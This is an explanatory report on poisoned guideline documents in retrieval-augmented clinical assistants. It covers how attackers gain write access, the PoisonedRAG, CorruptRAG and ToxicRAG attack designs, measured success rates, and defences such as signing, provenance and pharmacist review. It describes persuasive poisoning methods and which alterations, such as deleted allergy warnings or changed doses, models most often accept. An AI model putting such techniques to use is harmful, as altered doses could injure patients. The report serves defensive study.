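# Poisoned guideline documents in retrieval-augmented clinical assistants: how they change recommendations and how to prevent it

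## How a clinical assistant uses documents, and who can change them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which a language model answers each question using passages retrieved from a document store when the question is asked. Without retrieval, the model relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date and is unlikely to cover a particular hospital's local rules. Retrieval lets it use this year's antibiotic guideline, for example, and cite the page. In a clinical assistant that uses RAG, a doctor or pharmacist types a question about a dose or a referral and gets a short answer with a link to the guideline behind it.

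In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on 449 cardiology exam questions, with and without access to a store of 123 guidelines and textbooks. Every model scored higher with the store, though for five of them the gain could have been due to chance. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from about 25% to 57.5%. A model that improves that much relies heavily on the documents, so anyone who can edit them has a way to change its answers.

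A poisoned document is one that somebody has deliberately added or changed so that the assistant gives a wrong answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the attacker doesn't have to change the model or the clinician's question. They sorted 135 works on RAG security by the point in the system where each attack or defence acts. Of 64 papers about attacks, 42 begin by planting bad content in the document store before anyone asks a question. Of 56 papers about defences, 4 put their main control at that point. These counts suggest that researchers have spent far more effort on attacking document stores than on protecting them, but they don't measure how often anyone attacks a hospital.

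### One guideline, from upload to answer

Eastmere Hospital does not exist, and neither does the antibiotic belmacillin. Suppose that the hospital's invented guideline, "Urinary infection in adults, edition 4", contains these lines:

- Dose: belmacillin 400 mg by mouth every 8 hours for 7 days.
- Kidney limit: if creatinine clearance (a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood) is below 30 mL per minute, give 400 mg every 24 hours.
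- Allergy: do not give belmacillin to anyone who has had a severe reaction to penicillin.

A pharmacist uploads the guideline as a PDF. Software extracts the text and cuts it into passages that the system will later search. Cutting methods vary. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, split two German guidelines, on narrowed neck arteries and on stroke, into 770 passages of at most 1,024 characters, with breaks at the ends of sentences. At the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo, Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, made 249 passages from the hospital's antimicrobial guide. They merged the columns of each table so that a drug, its dose, the substitute for allergic patients and the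 length of treatment could stay together in one passage. Eastmere's cruder software puts the dose and the kidney limit in one passage and the allergy warning in the next.

An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. The question will go through the same conversion, and the system will look for passages whose numbers point in a similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings A and B it is

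cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

where A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries and |A| is the length of A. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to see the idea. If an invented question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the dose passage has (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on visiting hours at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The measure concerns topic alone. A passage with the wrong dose of belmacillin is about belmacillin just as much as a passage with the right one.

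The embeddings go into an index, which makes them searchable. In the São Paulo system, each entry holds the passage, its embedding, an identifier, and a label naming the protocol and the body that issued it. Morales and colleagues put each protocol's version details and references in a separate passage, so the entry that holds a dose has no edition number or approver's name.

A doctor at Eastmere asks for the dose of belmacillin for a woman of 80 whose creatinine clearance is 25. The system embeds the question, ranks the passages and takes the best few; Vach and colleagues took five. (In their retrieval test, an old keyword search method, BM25, put the right passage in the top five 82.0% of the time, against 74.7% for the embedding model used in their main experiment.) Software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt with the question and standing instructions, and the model writes its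 answer: 400 mg every 24 hours, check for penicillin allergy, source "Urinary infection in adults, edition 4".

The doctor can see from that citation which document the text came from, but not whether the text is what the pharmacist approved. By this stage the guideline exists as a PDF, as passages and as embeddings. It may also exist as entries in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts, such as a drug and the allergies that rule it out) and as answers stored in a cache, which the system reuses when the same question comes up again. All of these are part of the document store, and a change to any of them can reach the doctor.

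Basic security tools help distinguish an approved copy from an altered one. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A different hash for edition 4 therefore reveals an edit, but not who made it. A digital signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. A provenance record gives a document's history, including who issued it, which edition it is, how it arrived and who approved it. None of these tools shows whether 400 mg was the right dose in the first place.

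### What real assistants draw on

Some products answer from a publisher's own reference work. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical intelligence for the entire care continuum* describes UpToDate Expert AI, which answers only from UpToDate. More than 7,600 clinicians write and edit UpToDate, and it is peer reviewed before publication. OpenEvidence, a medical search service for clinicians, licenses journals. OpenEvidence (2025) announced an agreement that gives it everything the *New England Journal of Medicine* and its sister titles have published since 1990.

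SmartGuideline is a British product based on national guidance. *AI Airlock pilot cohort* (Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, 2025) lists it among the candidates for the agency's trial scheme. The product combines RAG with knowledge graphs over material from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence: guidelines, summaries, patient leaflets and the British National Formulary, the standard British drug reference. Each answer cites its source document, and the product gives no answer when the material is insufficient.

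Local policy matters most for poisoning, because hospitals write it themselves and few outsiders read it. *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Eolas app gives staff in about 80% of hospitals in England access to their own hospital's guidelines. The paper tested Ask Eolas, a RAG feature within the app, in a simulation. All 15 clinicians who used it prescribed without error, against 9 of 15 with the ordinary app and 7 of 15 with the guidelines in their traditional form. The result is impressive, though the test was small and took place at one site. However, "without error" meant in agreement with the hospital's guideline, so wrong prescriptions based on an altered guideline would have counted as correct if the scorers had used the same altered copy. Participants also liked the links to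 the source, and one clinician said they "helped me trust the answer".

The assistant at Seattle Children's Hospital draws on the hospital's own library of clinical pathways, which are step-by-step treatment protocols. The library contains hundreds of thousands of pages of PDFs, according to *Inside the AI-powered assistant helping doctors work faster and better* (Migita and Massot, 2025). Google's Gemini model extracts structured descriptions from the PDFs, and clinicians curate them. The assistant first searches these descriptions, then picks the most relevant PDFs and displays the sections behind its answer.

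Clinical assistants increasingly combine these sources. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, has connected OpenEvidence to its patient records and plans to add its own pathways and protocols to the platform, where they will appear beside the literature (Cedars-Sinai, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a similar combination of clinical search over studies and guidelines with whatever the hospital keeps in Microsoft SharePoint, Teams and Outlook. In September 2026 OpenAI added connectors to patient records and to nine official sources, including PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and DailyMed, which holds American drug labels (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). The document store an auditor has to check may therefore be spread over several companies' systems, each with its own list of people who can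 write to it.

### The routes to write access

| Route | What the attacker can change | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Insider with edit rights | Any guideline that person may edit, by an in-place edit or a new document | The insider's name and the time in the version history, on an edit that resembles ordinary work |
| Stolen account | Whatever the account's owner could change | The owner's name on the edit, and perhaps a sign-in from an odd place or at an odd hour |
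| Open upload folder | New documents, and old ones if the folder allows overwriting | A file date, and often no personal name |
| Compromised supplier feed | Any document the supplier delivers, at every hospital that takes the feed | Locally, a routine update; otherwise the supplier's logs, or a mismatch with the publisher's edition |
| Automatic intake of published papers | Additions only | A public paper with a date and author names, which may be false |
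| Direct write to passages, embeddings, graph or cache | The material behind the answer, while the PDF stays intact | Nothing in the document's history; a database entry if logging is on |

The traces are useful only if the hospital keeps logs and someone reads them. Suppose someone at Eastmere changes "every 24 hours" to "every 8 hours" in the kidney line, which triples the daily dose for the patients least able to clear the drug. The version history shows the pharmacist's name whether the pharmacist made the change or a thief used the pharmacist's password. Only the sign-in log can distinguish the two, and even that may be inconclusive because hospital staff work at all hours from many machines.

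Upload and edit rights deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. The entry for the clinical search tool Medwise in Digital Marketplace, the British government's catalogue of software for public bodies, describes a dashboard where administrators upload local guidelines and approve website content. This restricts who can change the documents, provided that few people are administrators. A connection to SharePoint can give many more people that ability. A hospital may have given forty people edit rights to a folder years ago for convenience, and once the folder is connected to an assistant, all forty can change clinical answers. Connecting Outlook adds a source that even strangers can put text into, by sending an email. OpenAI describes role-based access controls and audit logs for its product. These help to establish who used the assistant and what they could see, but they do not stop someone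 with legitimate edit rights from changing a file in the connected folder.

A single break-in at a supplier could alter the same dose in every hospital that takes its feed. The editorial process at a publisher such as Wolters Kluwer protects the text only until publication, so an attacker who alters the text between publication and delivery bypasses that process. The hospital would receive the altered text as an update from a source it trusts, on the usual day.

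When a system takes in papers automatically, an outsider can add a document without breaking in or having an account at the hospital. An attacker who publishes a false paper on belmacillin cannot change Eastmere's guideline, but can add a conflicting document to the same collection. The effect depends on how the system ranks the two. The São Paulo assistant uses papers and websites when the hospital's protocols lack the needed information, so an outsider's best chance there would be a subject the protocols do not cover. Morales and colleagues also instruct the model never to recommend a drug outside the listed protocols, which should limit the damage if the model follows the instruction.

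Direct writes to the derived copies are the hardest to notice, because everyone's instinct is to open the PDF, and the PDF is fine. Each copy fails in its own way:

- A changed passage puts a wrong dose in front of the model.
- A changed embedding can keep the allergy warning from ever matching a question about belmacillin, although every word of the warning is still there.
- In a graph, the attacker can cut the link between the drug and the allergy.
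- A false answer in the cache goes out to each later user who asks the same thing, with no retrieval at all, until the entry expires.

Rebuilding the index from a clean PDF repairs the passages and embeddings but may leave the graph and cache unchanged. Xu and colleagues also list attacks on the loading step, where an attacker hides text in a file so that the extraction software picks it up. A reviewer who reads the page on a screen may then approve the file without seeing the hidden text.

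At Seattle Children's, documents can also change in a way that none of these rows covers. Clinicians can send feedback on an answer, which goes into a log, and Migita and Massot write that the assistant can update the PDF itself if the mistake was there. The assistant also corrects typing errors in the documentation automatically. Migita and Massot do not mention anyone approving each change to a PDF before it takes effect. If nobody does, anyone who can send feedback has some indirect power to edit a treatment protocol. A pharmacist should check any correction to a dose before it takes effect, even if it appears to fix only a typing error.

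### Poisoning and the problems that resemble it

Several other faults can produce the same wrong dose on the doctor's screen, and they need different repairs.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier, at the company that builds the model. An attacker plants false text where the developer will collect it, and training works the falsehood into the model's parameters, where Eastmere cannot delete it. A poisoned document in the hospital's own store is easier to remove, because deleting it and everything derived from it eliminates the source of the error.

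Prompt injection is text that gives the model instructions, such as a hidden line in a PDF that tells the model to leave out allergy warnings. A document can also contain false facts, such as a wrong dose, with or without an injection. The distinction matters when a hospital buys protection, because a product that detects instructions will miss a sentence that only states the wrong dose. Xu and colleagues make the general point that detecting injections does not by itself prevent poisoning of the document store.

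A hallucination is a statement the model makes up. If the assistant gives a dose that appears in none of the retrieved passages, a doctor who opens the citation will see that the source doesn't support it. If the dose comes from a poisoned document, the source does support it, so a doctor who checks the citation ends up more confident in the wrong dose than one who doesn't.

Plain retrieval failure is probably more common than any of these. Vach and colleagues traced 80% of the wrong answers in their test to retrieval problems, such as passages about the wrong procedure or tables that had become unreadable, and 16% to the model's reasoning. The best of their four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave fully correct answers to 70.6% of the questions. Those models date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, but a better model still cannot use a passage it never receives. These accidental errors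 also give an attacker some cover, because a clinician who catches one bad answer will normally blame the software.

Outdated guidance is genuine text that is no longer correct. If edition 3 of the belmacillin guideline stays in the store after edition 4 arrives, the patient may still get the old dose without any attack. A signature would not help, because someone properly approved edition 3 at the time. An edition number in the provenance record would help if the software checks it.

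### False medical documents that reached AI systems

The best-known case is a deliberate test by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, who made up a condition named bixonimania, a discolouration around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She described the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She invented a university and a researcher, mentioned the condition in a few blogs, and posted papers about it as preprints, which appear online without peer review. The papers were full of warnings: the lead author's surname and first name translate as "the Lying Loser", the methods section includes a statement that the whole paper is made up, and colleagues on the Starship Enterprise are thanked in the acknowledgements.

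Popular chatbots suggested bixonimania anyway, though only after Osmanovic Thunström, asking about red eyelids, had ruled out likelier causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed journal article then cited the condition as real, which she thinks made chatbots treat it as even more credible. The preprint server's record supports part of this account. It shows that *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) went online on 6 May 2024 and that the server withdrew it on 10 April 2026 for fabricated content. Any system that automatically collects papers could therefore have taken in the fake during the 23 months it was public.

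It is less clear which kind of poisoning this was. Osmanovic Thunström attributes it mainly to training data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. She also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time, and she noticed the effect "immediately", which sounds more like live search than training. She does not separate the two in her account. Live search is the closer parallel for a hospital because it resembles an assistant that fetches new papers on its own.

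The experiment targeted public chatbots and involved no break-in. It is good evidence that claims from an obviously false paper on a preprint server can end up in medical answers and even in a journal, but not that anyone has altered a dose in a hospital's own guidelines. It is still unknown whether anyone has done that deliberately. Hospitals and vendors mostly describe these systems in announcements and usability studies, which are unlikely to report attacks, and a hospital that does not compare its passages with its approved PDFs could have been attacked without knowing.

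## How an altered document becomes a recommendation

A false dose in the document store can do harm only if the retriever selects the false passage for the doctor's question and the model repeats the dose in its answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) turns these two steps into formal conditions, and researchers still use its attack as a baseline.

### The two conditions

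Let D be the document store, G the texts an attacker adds to it, Q the question and R the wrong answer the attacker wants. The system retrieves the k passages most similar to the question, which together form the set E(Q; D ∪ G). LLM(Q; C) is the model's answer to Q when its prompt contains the passages C. A poisoned text P should then satisfy:

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ G), so P is among the k retrieved passages.
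- Generation condition: LLM(Q; P) = R, so the model gives the attacker's answer when P is the only passage it has.

The second condition is a simplification, because the retriever will usually return P with other passages. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces R on its own is also more likely to produce it alongside other passages. The attack succeeds on a question if LLM(Q; E(Q; D ∪ G)) = R, and the attack success rate is the share of target questions on which it succeeds. In the Eastmere example, Q is the question about belmacillin for a patient with a creatinine clearance of 25, and R is "400 mg every 8 hours".

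Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. They chose 100 questions for each collection and added five poisoned texts per question. The system retrieved five passages at a time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The seven other models they tried gave similar results. Their attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model. The collections' size gave little protection, because a poisoned text competes only with the few passages on the same subject.

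The attack rarely succeeds unless the altered text both reaches the model and supports the false answer. Texts that matched the question closely but made no false claim reached the model every time on the first collection, but succeeded only 3% of the time. Texts tuned only to force the answer never reached the model, and succeeded 2% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. The poisoned texts were among the retrieved passages for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. A hospital that tests its assistant with a general set of questions would therefore probably not notice the attack unless the set included the attacker's question.

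### Editing a guideline and adding one

The attacker in PoisonedRAG adds documents to the store. A later study, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also has the attacker add documents, and specifies that the attacker cannot change or delete anything already there. An insider at Eastmere with edit rights can change existing documents, which makes the attack easier.

When an insider changes "every 24 hours" to "every 8 hours" in the kidney line, the edited passage replaces the genuine one in the document store. Similarity scores reflect the topic and hardly the dose, which is also a problem for automatic checks, so the edited passage might score 0.95 or 0.97 where the genuine one scored 0.96. It keeps its place in the ranking, and the insider meets the retrieval condition without knowing anything about retrieval.

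Retrieval also misses the edited passage when it would have missed the original. The main embedding model that Vach and colleagues tested missed the right passage for about a quarter of the questions, and an edit to that passage would not have reached the prompt either. Better retrieval would bring the right passage into the prompt more often, which helps doctors if the passage is intact and helps whoever edited it just as much if it is not.

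Editing a guideline in place also removes the correct dose, so nothing in the store contradicts the false one unless another document, such as the pharmacy's own drug list or a national reference, repeats the correct dose. When an attacker adds a document instead, the genuine guideline is still in the store, and the model will often receive both "every 24 hours" and "every 8 hours". An edited guideline also keeps its genuine title and edition number, whereas an added document needs a believable title of its own.

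In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an experiment that resembles an in-place edit. They took 249 drug-dose questions from UpToDate pages and multiplied the dose in the original text by factors from 0.1 to 10. The model received the altered text without a correct copy. They did the same for news, sports records, dates, names and places, for a total of 1,294 questions. Across the six subjects, when GPT-4o had answered correctly without any document, it switched to the false value 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Both models are from 2024, but the gap between them suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal.

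The results would probably be worse in a hospital, because those figures cover only questions that the model could already answer. GPT-4o could correctly answer about 58% of the drug questions, which concerned standard doses in a widely used reference. It would be very unlikely to have learned a dose that one hospital had set for itself.

### What makes a model follow the false passage

Wu and colleagues found that models adopted false values far from their own answers less often than values closer to them. In one example, the unaltered reference text gave a maximum daily dose of 30 mg for olanzapine, an antipsychotic. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the text. It still answered 20 mg when the altered text gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the text gave 45 mg. A tenfold overdose is therefore less likely to get through than a moderate one, though for some drugs a moderate overdose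 is enough to injure someone. Implausibility is an unreliable safeguard. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found that nine models mostly accepted medical "evidence" in favour of toxic substances and household objects.

Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) show how much this depends on what the model could have learned in training. They asked models about news events and gave them a single false passage each time. The prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. For events from before the models' training data ended, the five models tested adopted the false answer 34% to 82% of the time. For later events, with a sixth model added, the range was 72% to 94%. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 43% to 92%.

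These questions were about news and came with one passage and no information about its source, so the percentages won't carry over directly to a clinic. But a hospital's local dose is similar to an event after the training cutoff, because the model has probably never seen it. Newer models may well resist false statements better where they have learned the correct answer, but general ability alone won't let them infer that Eastmere's committee chose 24 hours.

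The instructions around the passage also affect how often models adopt its false answer. Lai and Huang told the models to give the passage priority on 902 of the later events, and all five models tested this way adopted the false answer about 97% of the time. Asking the model to check the passage did not reliably help. When a prompt told GPT-5.1 to assess whether the passage was reliable but still to answer from it, adoption of false answers on the older events rose from 43% to 75%. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first did better on the older events, with almost no loss of accuracy when the passage was true. It helped much less on the later events, where adoption by o4-mini, the only model tested, fell from 82% to 75%.

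Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, found that a plain instruction had a similar benefit. They gave models 2,250 questions with corrupted passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 73.5% when instructed to override passages that conflicted with established facts. Three Claude models scored 76% to 79% with the ordinary prompt. Gemini had written the corrupted passages, which may have made them harder for it to reject.

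Developers of clinical assistants often tell the model to stay within the approved guidelines, as Morales and colleagues did in São Paulo, because that reduces invented answers. But the same instruction makes the model more likely to repeat an altered dose. Hospitals should probably keep the instruction anyway, since the model's own memory of local doses is very unreliable, and find other ways to protect against altered documents.

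Passages that agree with each other have more influence on a model's answer. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o four related documents alongside the altered one, the share of false values it adopted fell from 58% to 38%. For Claude Opus, the share fell from 29% to 24%. However, the extra documents also lowered Claude Opus's accuracy on the drug questions from 83% to 72% when the main document was correct. Zou and colleagues tried diluting their five poisoned texts by retrieving 50 passages, so that only a tenth of the retrieved passages were false. The attack still succeeded on 41% of the questions in one collection.

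Other retrieved passages can dilute a false one only if they answer the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most of 50 ordinary questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. A search for belmacillin at Eastmere might return one passage with the kidney dose and four about urine samples, fluid intake and when to call a specialist, none of which would contradict a false dose.

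The order of passages also has some effect. In *HealthContradict* (2025), a test with conflicting health documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini tended to do better when the correct passage came before the incorrect one. An in-place edit replaces the correct passage, so there is none to put first.

### When one added document is enough

Five poisoned documents about one drug might attract attention in a hospital's document store, so Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to one text per question. Under this limit, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 52% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the document collection. Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, uses a text that presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. It succeeded 84% to 98% of the time.

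The gap between PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG comes from the generation step. With GPT-4o-mini on the first collection, the system retrieved both kinds of text at least 98% of the time, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on 69% of questions and CorruptRAG on 97%. When Zhang and colleagues added correct passages as a defence, success fell to 14% for PoisonedRAG but only to 80% for CorruptRAG. Correct passages protect much better against a text that merely contradicts them than against one that gives the model a reason to disregard them.

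The ToxicRAG attack, published in September 2026, uses a single document containing a story in which new findings overturned the old answer and named authorities accepted the change. Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61% to 91% across three collections and four models. On the first collection, a ToxicRAG document or another poisoned text from the same test ranked first for 47% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 86% to 91%. With PoisonedRAG texts, a poisoned text ranked first for 90% of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 30% to 46%. A poisoned text had to reach the prompt to work, but ranking higher there did not make up for being less persuasive.

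The exact figures warrant caution because Lu and colleagues used small models, ran each test once, and indexed fewer than 130 genuine passages out of 2.7 million for the first collection. It is also unclear how much the named authorities contribute, since asking for 25 of them instead of five made little difference.

Still, the approach is a bad fit for hospitals because they do replace guidelines. A genuine edition 5 of the belmacillin guideline would also state that edition 4 is out of date and name the committee that approved the change. The model has only the wording, which can be identical in the genuine and false editions. Someone has to tell them apart using information from outside the text, such as a provenance record that the attacker cannot write to.

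### Which settings mattered across 432 configurations

Most of these studies vary one or two things at a time. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tried every combination of two question collections, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of databases, two passage lengths, two amounts of overlap between passages and two models. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 configurations. They then estimated the average effect of each setting. These five had the largest effects on the attack success rate:

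| Change to the system | Change in attack success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as the model instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 |
| Retrieval through a graph of linked documents instead of BM25 keyword search | −14.3 |
| Retrieval by embeddings instead of BM25 | −7.3 |
| Poison in two databases instead of one | +6.2 |
| Two databases instead of one | −4.4 |

The choice of model had the largest effect. Gpt-oss-120b was less likely than Llama 4 Scout to decline to answer, and more likely to follow the poisoned text. A buyer who prefers an assistant that always answers may choose the more vulnerable product.

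A second, clean copy of the collection reduced the attack's success by 4.4 points. If the attacker poisoned both copies, the two database effects add up to 1.8 points above the starting level. This suggests that a second source helps a hospital only if no single person or supplier feed can change both.

A poisoned text was 9.2 percentage points more likely to reach the model when the system retrieved five passages instead of two. In the configurations of Pereira and colleagues, retrieving more passages could bring in a poisoned text that had ranked just too low. Retrieving more weakened PoisonedRAG, by contrast, because nearly all of Zou and colleagues' five poisoned texts were already in the prompt, so any further passages were clean. Changing the passage length between 512 and 768 tokens (word fragments), or the overlap between 64 and 100 tokens, made little difference.

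The study covers 100 pairs of questions, two models and one kind of attack. That attack relied on sharing words with the question, and BM25 ranks passages by shared words, so the other retrievers' advantage may shrink against an attack designed for them. The advantage would probably disappear against an in-place edit of a genuine document, because a retriever that is good at finding the dose passage will be just as good at finding it after someone changes the dose. Switching retrievers is therefore unlikely to protect a hospital much against insiders.

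### From a false passage to wrong decisions

An attack success rate covers retrieval and generation together. It leaves out how often anyone asks the question and what the doctor does with the answer. A simple product includes all four:

wrong decisions per week = relevant questions × share retrieved × share adopted × share acted on

Each share applies to the cases left over from the step before. With invented numbers for Eastmere, suppose that staff ask 40 questions a week that depend on the kidney line. The system retrieves the altered passage for 90% of them, which leaves 36. The model gives the false dose in half of those, which leaves 18. Doctors act on half of those answers:

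40 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9 wrong decisions a week

The attack success rate in this example is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. If it were 97%, as Zou and colleagues measured on their first collection, the same 40 questions would lead to about 19 wrong decisions. The share of wrong answers that doctors act on is the hardest to guess. One half may be too low, because a doctor who asks about a dose is often unsure of it, and a link to the hospital's own guideline is reassuring.

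Different controls lower different factors. The reductions below are as invented as the starting numbers:

| Control | Factor it lowers | Invented change | Wrong decisions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the assistant away from some high-risk dose questions | Relevant questions | 40 to 20 | 4.5 |
| Limits on edit rights, signing, and review before a document enters the store | Share retrieved | 0.9 to 0, if the control stops the altered passage | 0 |
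| A second source for the model, or an automatic check that withholds a suspect dose | Share adopted | 0.5 to 0.2 | 3.6 |
| A pharmacist's check of the prescription | Share acted on | 0.5 to 0.1 | 1.8 |

In the third row, "adopted" means that the false dose reaches the doctor's screen. If a check blocks the answer, the dose doesn't count as adopted, even if the model had included it in the answer.

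Controls on what enters the store either stop an edit or leave its harm unchanged. If signing and review stop nine attempted edits out of ten, the tenth still causes nine wrong decisions a week, the same as with no control. Later controls reduce the harm from an edit that gets through, but rarely to zero. These limits are a strong reason to have both kinds.

The product also probably overstates how well safeguards work in combination. With the second source and the pharmacist together, the total would be 40 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 a week, assuming each worked as well on the errors the other had missed. But both a model and a pharmacist are more likely to reject a tenfold overdose than a moderate one, so the doses that get past the first check will tend to be the ones that look normal to the second.

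An altered passage that causes nine wrong decisions a week will cause 72 in eight weeks. Removing it after one week would prevent 63 of them, even if no other control had worked.

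## What tests on medical questions have found

How often poisoning leads to wrong decisions depends on how often the system retrieves an altered passage and how often the model then follows it. Most tests on medical questions measure only one of the two, and each study defines success differently, so the headline figures are hard to compare. In one study, a model preferred an altered guideline to the genuine one in 40.6% of decisions. In another, an AI judge rated 53% of answers at least moderately harmful.

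### Whether the system retrieves the false document

An early medical test, reported by Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, covered only retrieval. It combined three medical collections, three embedding models, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted information, for a total of 225 set-ups. The collections were textbooks (about 126,000 texts), the clinical reference StatPearls (301,000) and a random sample of 2 million PubMed abstracts. Depending on the set-up, planted documents were among the top two results for the questions they targeted 58% to 100% of the time.

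The largest collection gave no more protection than the smallest, and a specialised embedding model helped little. With MedCPT, an embedding model trained on biomedical text, the planted document reached the top two results 68% to 99% of the time. This is partly because genuine passages often match a question only loosely. With a general-purpose embedding model, the angle between a question and the textbook passages retrieved for it was about 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.34. A document written for that question can easily score higher. The attacker also did not need the question's exact wording. After GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the planted documents still reached the top two about 80% of the time in most set-ups.

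Xian and colleagues did not test what a language model would do with these documents. Much of the planted information, such as invented personal details, would not have changed a treatment anyway. Their results mainly concern outsiders who add documents rather than insiders who edit existing guidelines.

Retrieval is harder to attack when the assistant searches by image. A radiology assistant may take a new chest X-ray, find the most similar one in its store and give the model the attached report. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assumed that the attacker does not know which images doctors will submit. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a search has many close matches besides a planted image. The researchers planted 40 image-and-report pairs, less than 1% of each collection, after changing the images slightly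 to match a wider range of searches. In one example, the changes raised the share of searches that returned the planted image among the top five from 0.01% to 5%.

### Choosing between a genuine guideline and an altered one

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a preprint mostly from the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave the model the altered text directly. They used 500 invented emergency and hospital cases, each with a clinical question. For each case, the researchers took a short excerpt from a real guideline and made a second version with one deliberate change, such as a deleted allergy warning or a higher dose. They showed the model the case, the question and both excerpts, labelled A and B, and asked it to pick the more trustworthy excerpt.

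The 21 models made 10,500 decisions in total and picked the altered excerpt in 4,266 of them, or 40.6%. Random guessing would have picked it 50% of the time. DeepSeek Reasoner did best, with 78.2% correct, and Mixtral-8x7B, a model from 2023, did worst, with 44%. The three models that reason step by step before answering averaged 71.2% correct, against 57.4% for the other 18.

The models' choices depended more on the order of the excerpts than on their content. Models chose the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the genuine excerpt came first, but in only 36.7% when the altered one did. A model that always chose the first excerpt would score 100% and 0% in those two situations, and 50% overall. GPT-4o-mini came close to that, with 98.8% and 7.5%. The order had the least effect on Qwen3-235B, which scored 73.8% and 65.9%.

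In a working assistant, the ranking usually sets the order of the excerpts. If someone adds an altered copy of Eastmere's guideline beside the genuine one, the two will have nearly the same similarity score, and a tiny difference in wording could decide which comes first. In the ToxicRAG tests, a high rank did not make up for an unpersuasive text, but the excerpts here were almost identical, so the models had little except their order to distinguish them.

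The models' explanations support this reading. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent, and in another 17.6% it gave their order as its reason. The appendix to the preprint by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gives the same percentages for only 1,327 wrong choices by six models, so the breakdown may not cover all 21 models. The models' stated confidence would have been a poor warning, since by the appendix's count it was 0.9 or higher in 40% of the wrong choices.

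The 40.6% does not estimate how often an assistant would give a wrong dose. In some ways the forced choice was easier than clinical use. The prompt told the model to judge trustworthiness, which a doctor asking about a dose does not do. The model also always had the genuine text for comparison, whereas an in-place edit removes it.

In other ways the test was harder, because the model had to choose even when it found no reason to, whereas an assistant can report that two documents disagree or decline to answer. Omar and colleagues also recorded only which excerpt the model chose, not whether it would go on to give dangerous advice. A model might choose an excerpt that has lost its penicillin warning, then find the allergy in the patient's record and recommend another drug.

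### Which alterations pass most easily

The main text and the appendix of the Mount Sinai preprint give different failure rates for each kind of change. A failure means the model chose the altered excerpt.

| Change to the excerpt | Failures, main text | Failures, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Drug safety warning removed | 62% | 58% |
| Allergy information removed | 55% | 46% |
| Contraindication removed or reversed | 55% | 46% |
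| Dose changed | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong patient group added | 50% | 46% |
| False endorsement added | 47% | 43% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44% | 40% |
| Prompt injection added | 44% | 38% |
| Invented citation added | 39% | 34% |
| Marked as an outdated version | 12% | 7% |

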